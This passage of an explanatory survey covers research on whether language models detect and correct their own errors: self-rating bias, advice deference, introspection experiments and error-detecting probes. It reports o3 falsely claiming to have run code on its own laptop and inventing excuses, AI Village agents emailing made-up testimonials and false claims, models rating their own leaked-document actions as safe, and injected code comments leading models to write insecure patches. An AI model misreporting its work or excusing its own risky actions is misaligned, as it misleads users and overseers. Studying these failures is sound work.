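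The model rated the correctness of its patch in the same turn that it wrote it, in its next turn when the user asked, or in a new chat where the user's message included the patch. GPT-5's ratings separated its working patches from its failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new chat, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Given a random working patch and a random failing one, it would therefore rank them wrongly about 1% of the time in a new chat, 8% in the next turn and 11% in the same turn.

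This result is stronger evidence for the ownership explanation than the blind spot is, because it covers good work as well as bad. If GPT-5 had raised its ratings of all patches in its own turn by the same amount, the AUROC would have stayed the same. Instead, ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones. The limited rating scale could explain some of this. A patch already rated 9 or 10 has little room to rise, so even a uniform tendency to rate higher would move failing patches closer to working ones and create ties. Either way, the ratings became less useful for choosing which patches to accept.

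GPT-5 also had the information it needed to rate the patches, since it sorted them almost perfectly in a new chat, with an AUROC of 0.99. That is very high for judging code without running it, and may partly reflect training data, because the issues and their fixes come from public software projects. But GPT-5 would have had that advantage in all three settings.

#### Real authorship and stated authorship

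Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared in Claude's own turns. Across the other pairs of models, the bias was also strongest when a model rated work it had produced itself. Placing another model's patch in the rater's turn was usually not enough to cause the bias.

Khullar and colleagues also put insecure patches in new chats and described them as the model's own, as another model's, or without naming an author. A model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another, so telling a model that it wrote a patch does not by itself cause the bias.

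The researchers suggest that models recognise their own answers, but they did not establish how. Another possibility is that a model misreads the problem when it writes the patch, then misreads it again for the same reason when it sees the patch in the same conversation. Claude, when it sees GPT-5's patch, might not misread the problem the way GPT-5 did. With this explanation, a model could judge its own work leniently without recognising it as its own.

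#### Risky actions

The researchers also planted instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches, and kept only the patches with a security flaw. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that they had written it. Since all the patches were insecure, a general increase in leniency would be enough to explain this result, but it would not be enough to explain the drop in AUROC.

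Some individual ratings reversed. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 forwarded confidential documents to outsiders. It sometimes rated the disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new chat, but 0 when the conversation presented the action as the model's own. Reversals in the other direction were between five and ten times less common.

Models generally favour only their own work, but in 200 scenarios on topics such as phishing emails and malware warnings, they also rated actions they had not chosen as less risky when those actions appeared in their own turns. The researchers left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had acted harmfully.

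The main practical consequence is that testing an AI system on other people's work can overstate how well it checks its own. A developer who tests a checker on a fixed set of patches by other programmers could measure an AUROC of 0.99, then get 0.89 when the model checks its own patches as it goes. Khullar and colleagues' remedy is easy to apply, since a developer can copy the work into a new chat and ask for the rating there. The same method might help a user who wants to check a date for the Suez Canal, although small models' poor record on their natural errors suggests it may not help much.

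### Visible and hidden first answers

A model's earlier answer might influence it just by being visible. To test this, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". This procedure is impossible with people, because nobody can make them forget a choice they have just made.

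The second question also included advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and made its answer agree with Gemma's first answer, contradict it, or appear as "xx" too. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not.

Most of that gap comes from the opposing advice. When Gemma could see its first answer, it changed 39.2% of answers after opposing advice and none after supporting advice or no advice. When the first answer was hidden, it changed 85.0% after opposing advice. Its average across all advice conditions with the answer hidden was 32.5%, so it can have changed at most about 12.5% of hidden answers when it received no advice.

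#### Whether random sampling explains the difference

The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, which means that the program drew each answer at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. A model can then change its answer without reconsidering anything. If it gives one of two options a probability of *p*, the chance that two independent draws differ is

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is about 12.5% when *p* is 0.93, so random sampling could account for every change Gemma made when it had neither a visible answer nor advice. Kumaran and colleagues therefore treat this condition as a baseline.

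The program was still drawing at random when the answer was visible, so sampling does not explain why the changes vanished. For no changes to occur in thousands of draws, showing the answer must have raised its probability to nearly 1. Sticking to a first answer is not necessarily a fault here, because a fresh random draw would be no better, but the extra confidence is harder to justify.

The researchers measured Gemma's confidence directly from its probabilities, so randomness in sampling the final answer could not affect it. They first rescaled the probabilities to match how often Gemma was right. With its answer hidden and no advice, Gemma's final confidence was within 0.001 of the ideal on average. With its answer visible, its confidence was too high by 0.210, although it had learned nothing new about the city. Under Fleming and Daw's second-order model, a choice can be useful evidence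 if it came from a partly separate signal, but Gemma had only its own earlier output, which the same weights had produced from the same question.

The objection about sampling therefore weakens the comparison between 13.1% and 32.5%, but not the evidence that seeing an answer makes Gemma more confident in it. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. With no advice, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time when the answer was hidden and 0.7% of the time when it was visible, and seeing its answer again left it overconfident.

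#### Copying and authorship

Gemma might also have copied its visible answer without looking at the question again. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it was not just copying. The planted answers resemble the swapped photographs in the choice-blindness experiment, except that here an objectively right answer was easy to find. Gemma still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, averaged over the different kinds of advice.

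The bias also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were listed in the prompt, so it does not depend on the visible answer competing with facts the model has to recall. But the bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that a different model had given the first answer. Gemma then changed that answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

This result may be compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that statements about authorship hardly mattered, because they made those statements about patches in a user's message, where there was little bias to remove. Kumaran and colleagues appear to have left the answer in Gemma's turn and told it that the answer was not its own. Telling a model that it did not write something may be enough to remove a bias, even if telling it that it did is too weak to create one. Gemma was also told that the other model's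 accuracy was unknown, which could have lowered its confidence in the answer for reasons unrelated to ownership.

Kumaran and colleagues call their finding a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to remember the options they chose as better than they were. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models assign good features to the option they chose and bad ones to the option they rejected, which is closer to the human bias. They found this bias in GPT-4o and several other models, and reduced it by fine-tuning on examples that taught models to judge features regardless of which option they had chosen.

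### Giving way to opposing advice

A model that clings to its answers should be hard to argue with, but these models gave way easily. The probability that a first answer is right after an adviser contradicts it should be

$$\frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r)+(1-c)r}$$

where *c* is the model's confidence and *r* is the adviser's accuracy. If the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, and it should keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence fell by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average when its first answer was hidden. A fall that large would leave the model in this example about 37% confident, and it would switch. Supporting advice, by contrast, had only 1.1 times its ideal effect.

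Gemma even deferred to advisers described as no better than chance, whose advice it should have ignored. When its first answer was hidden, it usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless its initial confidence had been above about 77%.

| Model | Answers changed after opposing advice, first answer visible | Answers changed after opposing advice, first answer hidden | Fall in confidence relative to the ideal, first answer hidden |
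|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | not measured |

Much of this switching replaced right answers with wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B got about 75% of the questions right at first, and the opposing advice contradicted its answer whether it was right or wrong. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed 85 of every 100 answers. At most about 25 of those could have been wrong, so at least about 60 went from right to wrong. When Gemma could see its first answer, its bias towards that answer probably preserved more right answers than wrong ones.

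So the same model can be too confident in an answer it has just seen and too ready to drop it when someone disagrees. The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may reward deference, a tendency known as sycophancy. They note, though, that simple sycophancy should also make models overweight advice that agrees with them, and their models did not. A change of answer after criticism is therefore poor evidence that the model has found its mistake. GPT-4o gave up 83.8% of its visible answers in response to an imaginary adviser, and many of those answers were presumably right.

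### Why reasoning models correct more but still favour their own work

Reasoning models have small blind spots on Tsui's test, and some have negative ones. The Qwen3 models make a good comparison because they can work with or without a long chain of thought. With an error in its own turn, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without the chain of thought and 89.4% with it, averaged over the three test sets. Both modes used the same weights, so the model was capable of correcting these errors even when it didn't. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy without the chain of thought to 79.3%.

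Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before judging the risk of its code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce its bias. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model o1-preview also changed answers less often when they were visible (18.1%) than when they were hidden (42.6%).

These results are compatible because correcting an error while writing is a different task from rating finished work. In Tsui's test, a reasoning model can continue the text, write something like "Wait" and try again, as it practised in training. It succeeds if the new answer is right, even if it never judged the old one. When a model rates finished work, it gets no credit for solving the problem again. It has to compare any new solution with the old work and lower the old work's score accordingly, and training on text that shows a writer backtracking gives it little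 practice at that.

The errors also came from different sources. Tsui inserted other people's errors into the models' turns, whereas the bias in ratings was usually strongest when models had made the errors themselves. Khullar and colleagues report that longer reasoning sometimes weakened the bias, and suggest that this was because it made the finished work less like something the model had just written. Researchers could separate the two causes by having a reasoning model continue from its own natural errors in one run and rate them in another.

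## Conversations in which models justify false claims, and tests of their explanations

Final answers and ratings show that a model has kept an error, but not how the model justifies it. In April 2025, the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce published many examples of such justifications in a study of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which the lab had tested before its release.

### Code that o3 never ran

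In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. The model gave a very long number and claimed to have tested it with a program, although it could not run programs in this study. When the user questioned this, o3 described the test in more detail and wrote out its supposed results. The user then pointed out that the number was divisible by 3. o3 blamed a copying error and said the real prime was gone because it had closed the program.

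Transluce generated more than 1,000 conversations, with people or AI agents writing the user's messages. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own, outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models also claimed to have run code when they could not, and reasoning models did this more often than the company's GPT models.

The researchers proposed several causes. Training that rewards only a correct final answer does not encourage a model to describe its methods truthfully. A model trained with a code tool may also act as if it still has the tool when it doesn't. The proposed cause most relevant to defended errors is that OpenAI's system removes a reasoning model's private chain of thought after each reply. When a user asks how o3 found the number, the model no longer has access to the reasoning that produced it. It can admit this or make up a method, much as the choice-blindness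 volunteers gave reasons for photographs they had not chosen.

Missing reasoning can't explain why o3 claims to have run code in a first answer, though. Imitation of human writing may explain this better. A person who posts a large prime and says they tested it probably did run a program on a laptop, so the claim is a likely continuation of the text even though it is false when o3 makes it.

We cannot estimate from the 71 conversations how often o3 made such claims in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for them and most users never ask a chatbot where it ran its code. We also cannot tell from the transcripts whether o3 recognized that its claims were false. It may have written the copying story as a deliberate lie, or because it treated the earlier test as real and needed to explain the bad number.

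### False claims in the AI Village's emails

Transcripts that include a model's reasoning offer a little more evidence. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a project in which AI agents with their own computers and a group chat pursue open-ended goals. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

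Some of the falsehoods began with a misreading. The agents had built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International declined it in separate replies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Various agents later claimed in emails that Heifer found the tool valuable, and then that Heifer had adopted it.

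Opus had understood its own rejection correctly. Every prompt it received included its notes, which contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim, but Opus eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. The fact that contradicted this claim was therefore in Opus's prompt, not only in its training.

In a second batch of emails, which promoted a puzzle game, most of the agents stayed accurate for the first five to ten emails, then began to invent testimonials, user numbers and teachers who used the game. These false claims did not come from a misreading. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up the user numbers, the only comment about them in its reasoning was that such figures would "demonstrate relevance".

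After running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, Tekofsky had not found any reasoning in which an agent stated an intention to lie. This is only weak evidence that none intended to, since a model may not write down everything that influences it. A simpler way for falsehoods to take hold was that o3, when it could not find real data, often invented placeholders and later treated them as real. The project condenses each agent's memory over time, so a note that a name or figure was made up can disappear while the name or figure remains. Nobody was questioning the agents about their emails, so these cases show models repeating and embellishing false claims, not defending them under challenge as o3 did.

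### Explanations that do not match the process

Researchers can check a model's explanation more directly if they know how the model reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

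The tracing method works on a simplified stand-in for the model and may miss some steps, but it showed nothing like the schoolbook procedure. The answer was right, so the model had no error to hide. It had probably learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of examples, and nothing in training required the two to match. If a model can't describe how it got a right answer, a false account of how it got a wrong one is poor evidence that it is hiding the error.

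A model's text can also leave out a correction. In 2024 Yee and colleagues inserted errors into models' worked solutions and had the models continue. Sometimes a model pointed out the error and fixed it, but sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, as if the answer followed from the wrong step. Changes such as making the error more obvious affected the two kinds of recovery differently, which suggests that different processes produce them. The silent recoveries resemble those of the students who corrected their eye movements without reporting an error.

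Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in a newer model. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbusters, inserted an answer that contradicted its usual preference, and then asked for a final choice. In 28% of cases, the model returned to its usual preference but, when asked, still identified the inserted answer as its own. It did the opposite in only 4% of cases, saying the inserted answer was not its own but keeping it as its final choice.

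### Asking a model whether it meant a word

To test whether a self-report depends on a model's internal state, researchers can change that state and leave the text alone. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this at Anthropic, using prefilled words:

1. The user's message contains a sentence, such as one about a painting on a wall, and asks the model for the first word that comes to mind.
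2. The researcher fills in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually calls it an accident.
4. The researcher runs the conversation again with the same text, but adds a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations while it reads the sentence, before the prefilled word.
5. The user asks the same question, and the model now more often claims that it meant to say "bread".

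To find the pattern for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when a user asked about that word, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The injection then changes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\left(\mathbf{h}_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\mathbf{h}_{j}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words and tried strengths from 1 to 16.

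As controls, Lindsey compared the matching pattern with no injection and with the pattern for a different word, to check that the effect did not come from any disturbance at all. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, while the model read the user's question about it, did not have a similar effect. The model's verdict therefore depended on activations from before the word appeared. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten what it read. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in Opus 4.1 it peaked slightly past the middle layer.

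Once the model accepted the word, it also made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind. In one example, it then judged that reason too strange and backed down. So the same reply can contain a verdict that depends on the model's earlier activations and an invented justification.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B without adding an artificial pattern. They asked the model to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked it whether someone had prefilled the beginning. Across five topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced what the model had stored while reading the question with what it stores when a user asks it to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The swap lowered the probability even when made after the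 model had finished its answer, so the model seems to compare the answer with the stored question only when asked about prefilling.

The researchers describe the stored information as the model's intention, but information stored while the model reads a request to describe haggis also represents what the user asked for. The model may have judged the opening natural because it fitted the substituted question, without using any plan. Lindsey's copying check reduces this problem in the "bread" experiment, where the model's text still contained only the original sentence, but the check can't rule out that the injection made the sentence seem to be about bread.

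Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models are much less uncertain about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing other text. Llama could have used this difference to recognise a prefill, but its verdict did not seem to depend on it. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap that overlapped with the model's representations of uncertainty and surprise, the verdict stayed the same. Applying the rest reproduced the whole effect.

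### Detecting that something is unusual

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed an injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey repeated the injections with unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no rise in "yes" answers. That control would miss a small bias, because a model's answers about breathing underwater are much more certain than its answers about injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, offers stronger evidence against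 a general bias towards "yes". It traces a path through the model in which an injected concept activates features that suppress later features, which normally favour the answer "no". The researchers argue that a general bias does not fit this mechanism well.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the model is detecting. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are always both true or both false. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials with normal activations but an odd prompt, such as one telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of trials with real injections, 48.5% of trials with the odd prompt and none of the normal trials.

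Gemma had only two options, and a prompt that plants an obsession might reasonably count as injecting a thought. The researchers therefore repeated the test with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. Here is how Llama 3.1 70B answered with one version of the instructions:

| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injected thought" | Model answered "prompt manipulation" |
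|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Changed the activations | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Changed the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama detected most of the injections but attributed them to the prompt almost as often as to an injected thought. When it reported interference, it chose "injected thought" for 52% of the injections and 38% of the prompt changes, so it could barely tell them apart, if at all. It also missed more than half of the prompt changes, which it could have found by reading the message, so some of its failure may be due to a weak model or a confusing task.

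The result from Singh and colleagues counts mainly against treating a correct "yes" as proof that a model represents its own states. They do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they point out that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. They add that a model could pass their test using a simple detector for unusually large activations. Lindsey had also suggested that an anomaly detector might explain the original result. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations.

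Further studies differ on how much a model can report beyond the fact that something is odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models and found that they detected injections but often made up what the concept was. Their most common wrong guess was "apple". Hints made them much better at naming the concept but hardly better at noticing it, so the two abilities seem to be separate. The paper compares this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people really do sense that something is odd but invent the explanation.

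*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a model's answers carried information about which concept researchers had injected earlier in the conversation. The researchers injected the concept without changing the text and stopped before asking about it. A general sense that something was odd could not have told the model which concept it was. The paper acknowledges that anomaly detection combined with a lasting trace of the concept might explain both results.

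An intention check and an anomaly detector could both miss a model's ordinary mistakes. If a model has wrongly learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1867, that date would pass an intention check because it is what the model was going to write, and there would be no anomaly to detect. Similarly, a person who believed the date would show no error-related negativity. These experiments therefore show that some self-reports depend on a model's internal state, but not that the model has a signal for being wrong.

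### Claiming successes and disowning failures

Models are also unreliable at recognizing their own work. Wang and colleagues showed models records of coding work and asked whether they had produced it. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini, were more likely to claim successful work than failed work. A model that usually succeeds could reasonably infer that a failure was someone else's, so this pattern is not necessarily self-serving. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes.

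In the test with inserted preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised as inserted between 9% and 35% of the answers that opposed its own, depending on how they were inserted, and never disowned an answer it had actually given. With coding records, it sometimes relied on irrelevant clues, such as hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages. When the researchers only asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models rarely mentioned the inserted text, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

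### Confabulation or deception

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests models for lying by comparing what they state under pressure with what they state when asked neutrally. It found that many leading models contradicted themselves under pressure, and that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. o3's claim to own a laptop would probably count as a lie under this test, since the model would presumably say no if asked plainly whether it owns one. But a contradiction between two conversations does not show that the model had the true answer available in both, because the different questions may have led it to write as different kinds of speaker.

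"Confabulation" describes the addition example best, because the model had nothing to gain from its false account and probably had no access to the truth. The term also suits the invented reasons for "bread". It fits o3's account of its lost prime fairly well, because the reasoning behind the number was gone, although the story about a copying slip also protected o3's claim to have run a test.

The word makes some of the AI Village emails sound more innocent than they were. Opus had the charity's rejection in its prompt, and the invented testimonials served the goal of promoting the game. A person who sent those emails would be expected to account for them, even if they hadn't planned to lie. But the agents' reasoning shows no sign that they compared their claims with the facts and chose the false version, so indifference to the truth explains the emails at least as well as deception does.

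A model's admission that it made a false claim would not show whether it had registered the falsehood when it made the claim. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. If o3 had learned to confess that it had no laptop, it might have registered this all along or worked it out only when asked. To tell which, researchers would need to examine the model's activations as it wrote the original claim.

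## Studies that read signs of error from a model's internal activity

If a model keeps giving 1867 as the year the Suez Canal opened (it was 1869), further questions only produce more text. Researchers can instead look for an error signal in the activations behind the answer, usually by training a probe. Many probes predict errors well, but it is harder to establish what they detect. Models often get hard questions wrong, so a probe that responds only to difficulty can still predict errors.

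### How to build and test a correctness probe

A typical study goes like this:

1. The researchers ask a model many questions, often several times each, and save the answers.
2. A program marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. The researchers run the model over the saved text again, without changing its weights, and record the activations.
4. They divide the questions into a training set and a test set.
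5. They fit the probe on the training set, and use only that set to choose the layer and other settings.
6. They score the probe on the test set and compare it with cheaper predictors, such as the length of the answer or the probabilities of its tokens.

Mistakes at several of these steps can make a probe look better than it is. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can memorise which questions the model gets wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that this kind of leak inflated earlier results on the same model.

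The correctness labels used to train probes can also be misleading. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct. When Kirin raised the limit to 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. Many of the supposed errors had been solutions cut off by the limit, so a probe trained on those labels would partly predict length. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a grader that marked "true" as wrong when the reference answer was "yes".

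### From true statements to a model's own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models whether proposed answers were true, and trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations as it read them. Despite the title, they trained the network on statements they had compiled, not on lies the model had told.

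Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied errors in models' own answers. A probe trained on one kind of task often did poorly on another, which is evidence against a single, general signal of truth. They also found that a model may encode the right answer while consistently giving a wrong one. When they sampled many answers to a question and used a probe to choose among them, the probe could pick out a right answer that the model rarely gave.

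### Gnosis

Many of these probes read a single position in the text. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a larger reader called Gnosis. Its inputs are the final layer's activations across the whole answer and the model's attention maps, which record how much each position draws on each earlier one. Gnosis compresses these inputs to a fixed size and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It adds about 5 million parameters to a model with between 1.7 and 20 billion, whose own weights stay frozen.

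Gnosis learned from automatically marked answers to about 14,000 competition mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. For the largest model, generating the answers and training took about 12 hours and cost $25. These are the AUROCs for answers from the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B:

| Predictor | Competition mathematics | Trivia | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
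| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Separate reward model with 8 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, was better than Gnosis at ranking the mathematics answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B (0.92 against 0.85). But Gnosis transferred well between related models. A version trained on Qwen3 1.7B reached 0.93 on the mathematics answers of a related 4-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.96 of a version trained on the larger model.

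Gnosis was already near its peak accuracy after reading 40% of an answer. A program could use this to reduce computation by stopping answers that are likely to fail. The result also suggests that Gnosis often isn't detecting an error, since an answer that is 40% complete may not contain its error yet. Gnosis could instead be relying on the difficulty of the problem. The mathematics test mixed problems from the AMC, a competition for school students, with harder ones from later rounds and other contests. The main results pool all the answers, so difficulty alone could help predict which ones were wrong.

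### A hard question or a wrong answer

An invented example shows how well a probe can predict errors from question difficulty alone. A model answers two questions four times each, one about the year the Suez Canal opened and one about an obscure canal. The probe detects only whether a question is obscure, so it gives all four answers to the same question the same error score.

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error score given to each answer |
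|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Obscure canal | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |

Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives 16 pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in nine, lower in one, and the same in six. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (9 + 3)/16, or 0.75, even though the probe's scores don't depend on the answers. The six ties are the pairs in which both answers are to the same question, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 if researchers compare only those. A probe that detected the error itself would still score the wrong answer, 1867, above the right one, 1869.

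Probes can also do well by relying on other features of a question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) discusses tests that combine easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ended. A probe can separate the two kinds by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper therefore adds obscure questions about older events, and compares its probes with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, topic, length and keywords.

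#### What survives in a looped model

Kirin controlled for difficulty in a study of Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. "Looped" means that it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model received a few facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

Kirin first read the activations just before the line that gives the final answer. In one set, 56% of the responses already contained the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may have been checking a stated conclusion instead of predicting one. The main test therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from responses that did not yet contain a conclusion.

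The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But question length and the number of proof steps alone gave 0.686. Kirin then fixed an analysis in advance and generated 1,164 new questions that needed longer proofs. On these, token probabilities and simple facts about the question gave 0.681, the activations gave 0.683, and all of them combined gave 0.734. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement from adding activations ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the activations may have added nothing.

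Some of the signal remained when the comparison was limited to answers to the same question. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to one question, the probe identified the right answer 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Token probabilities and question features identified it 52% of the time.

Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not for wording. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens favoured the right answer in 75% of the pairs. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right more often when the wrong answer was going to state its conclusion first (76%, against 52% otherwise). Kirin suggests that the model may have been rushing towards a wrong answer. If so, the probe had found a sign of haste, which can occur without the model detecting its error.

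The same comparison gave 53% on school mathematics and 57% on a second version of Ouro, neither clearly better than chance. This control therefore leaves only a moderate signal on one logic task in one model, and a reader can find much of that signal in the text.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Following one answer from step to step also holds the question constant. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to track how a model's chance of success changes as it writes. They call this chance the value of the text so far, $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the question and the answer up to step $t$.

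They found that a probe could predict the value about as well from fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer as from all of them. They call these activations, each a single number, value neurons. When the probe used them before the model had written anything, its AUROC averaged 0.67 across four models and two test sets. Predicting from the length of the question gave 0.62, and for the smallest model this did better than the value neurons on both test sets. The result is only weak evidence about error detection, because the model had not yet made an error.

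The "dopamine neurons" are more relevant. They predict the temporal-difference error, which is the change in value from one step to the next:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

The discount $\gamma$ is so close to 1 here that it makes almost no difference. To estimate the values, the researchers had the model complete its answer several times from the end of each paragraph. Suppose that 8 of 10 completions are right when they start after the third paragraph, but only 3 of 10 when they start after the fourth. Then

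$$\delta_4 = 0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$$

and the fourth paragraph probably contains a mistake or a bad choice of method. The difficulty of the question affects both values, so much of its influence cancels out. The calculation resembles the reward prediction error that Holroyd and Coles used to explain the error-related negativity.

In one published example, a single neuron's activity drops just where the model makes a logical error. The overall results are much weaker. In one model, the rank correlation between the predicted and estimated changes in the chance of success averaged 0.281 across layers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. That figure covers only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Including changes as small as 0.1 lowered the correlation to 0.152. Some layers presumably did better than the average, and estimates from a few completions are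 noisy, which also lowers the correlation. So the dopamine neurons may carry information about particular mistakes, but they do not locate them reliably.

### Information that the text does not already contain

A probe's success is poor evidence that a model's activations contain special information about its errors if a careful reader could find the same errors from the text. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations add to a baseline that combined the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers.

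On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding activations to the baseline raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.849 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.747 to 0.806 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama often explained its choices, and when the baseline included those explanations, the gain shrank from 0.060 to 0.039. In a second task, the models had to recall the codes of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, and they sometimes made codes up. Qwen's activations alone reached an AUROC of 0.944, but adding them to the baseline, which had an AUROC of 0.989, raised it by less than 0.002. Activations can therefore contain information about errors that the baseline lacks, but a probe's high AUROC does not show how much.

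#### Probes on a model's judgment of its own answer

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, looked for extra information in a model's activations as it judges its own answer. Three models solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set. Each model then read its solution and judged it YES or NO. The researchers compared a probe on the activations at the position of the verdict with the probability of YES, not just with the written word.

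The table gives AUROCs for telling right solutions from wrong ones. The last column gives the AUROCs from seven visible features of the solution, such as its length and number of digits, without any activations.

| Model | Tested on | Probability of YES | Probe trained on the same collection | Probe trained on the other collection | Visible features, trained on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
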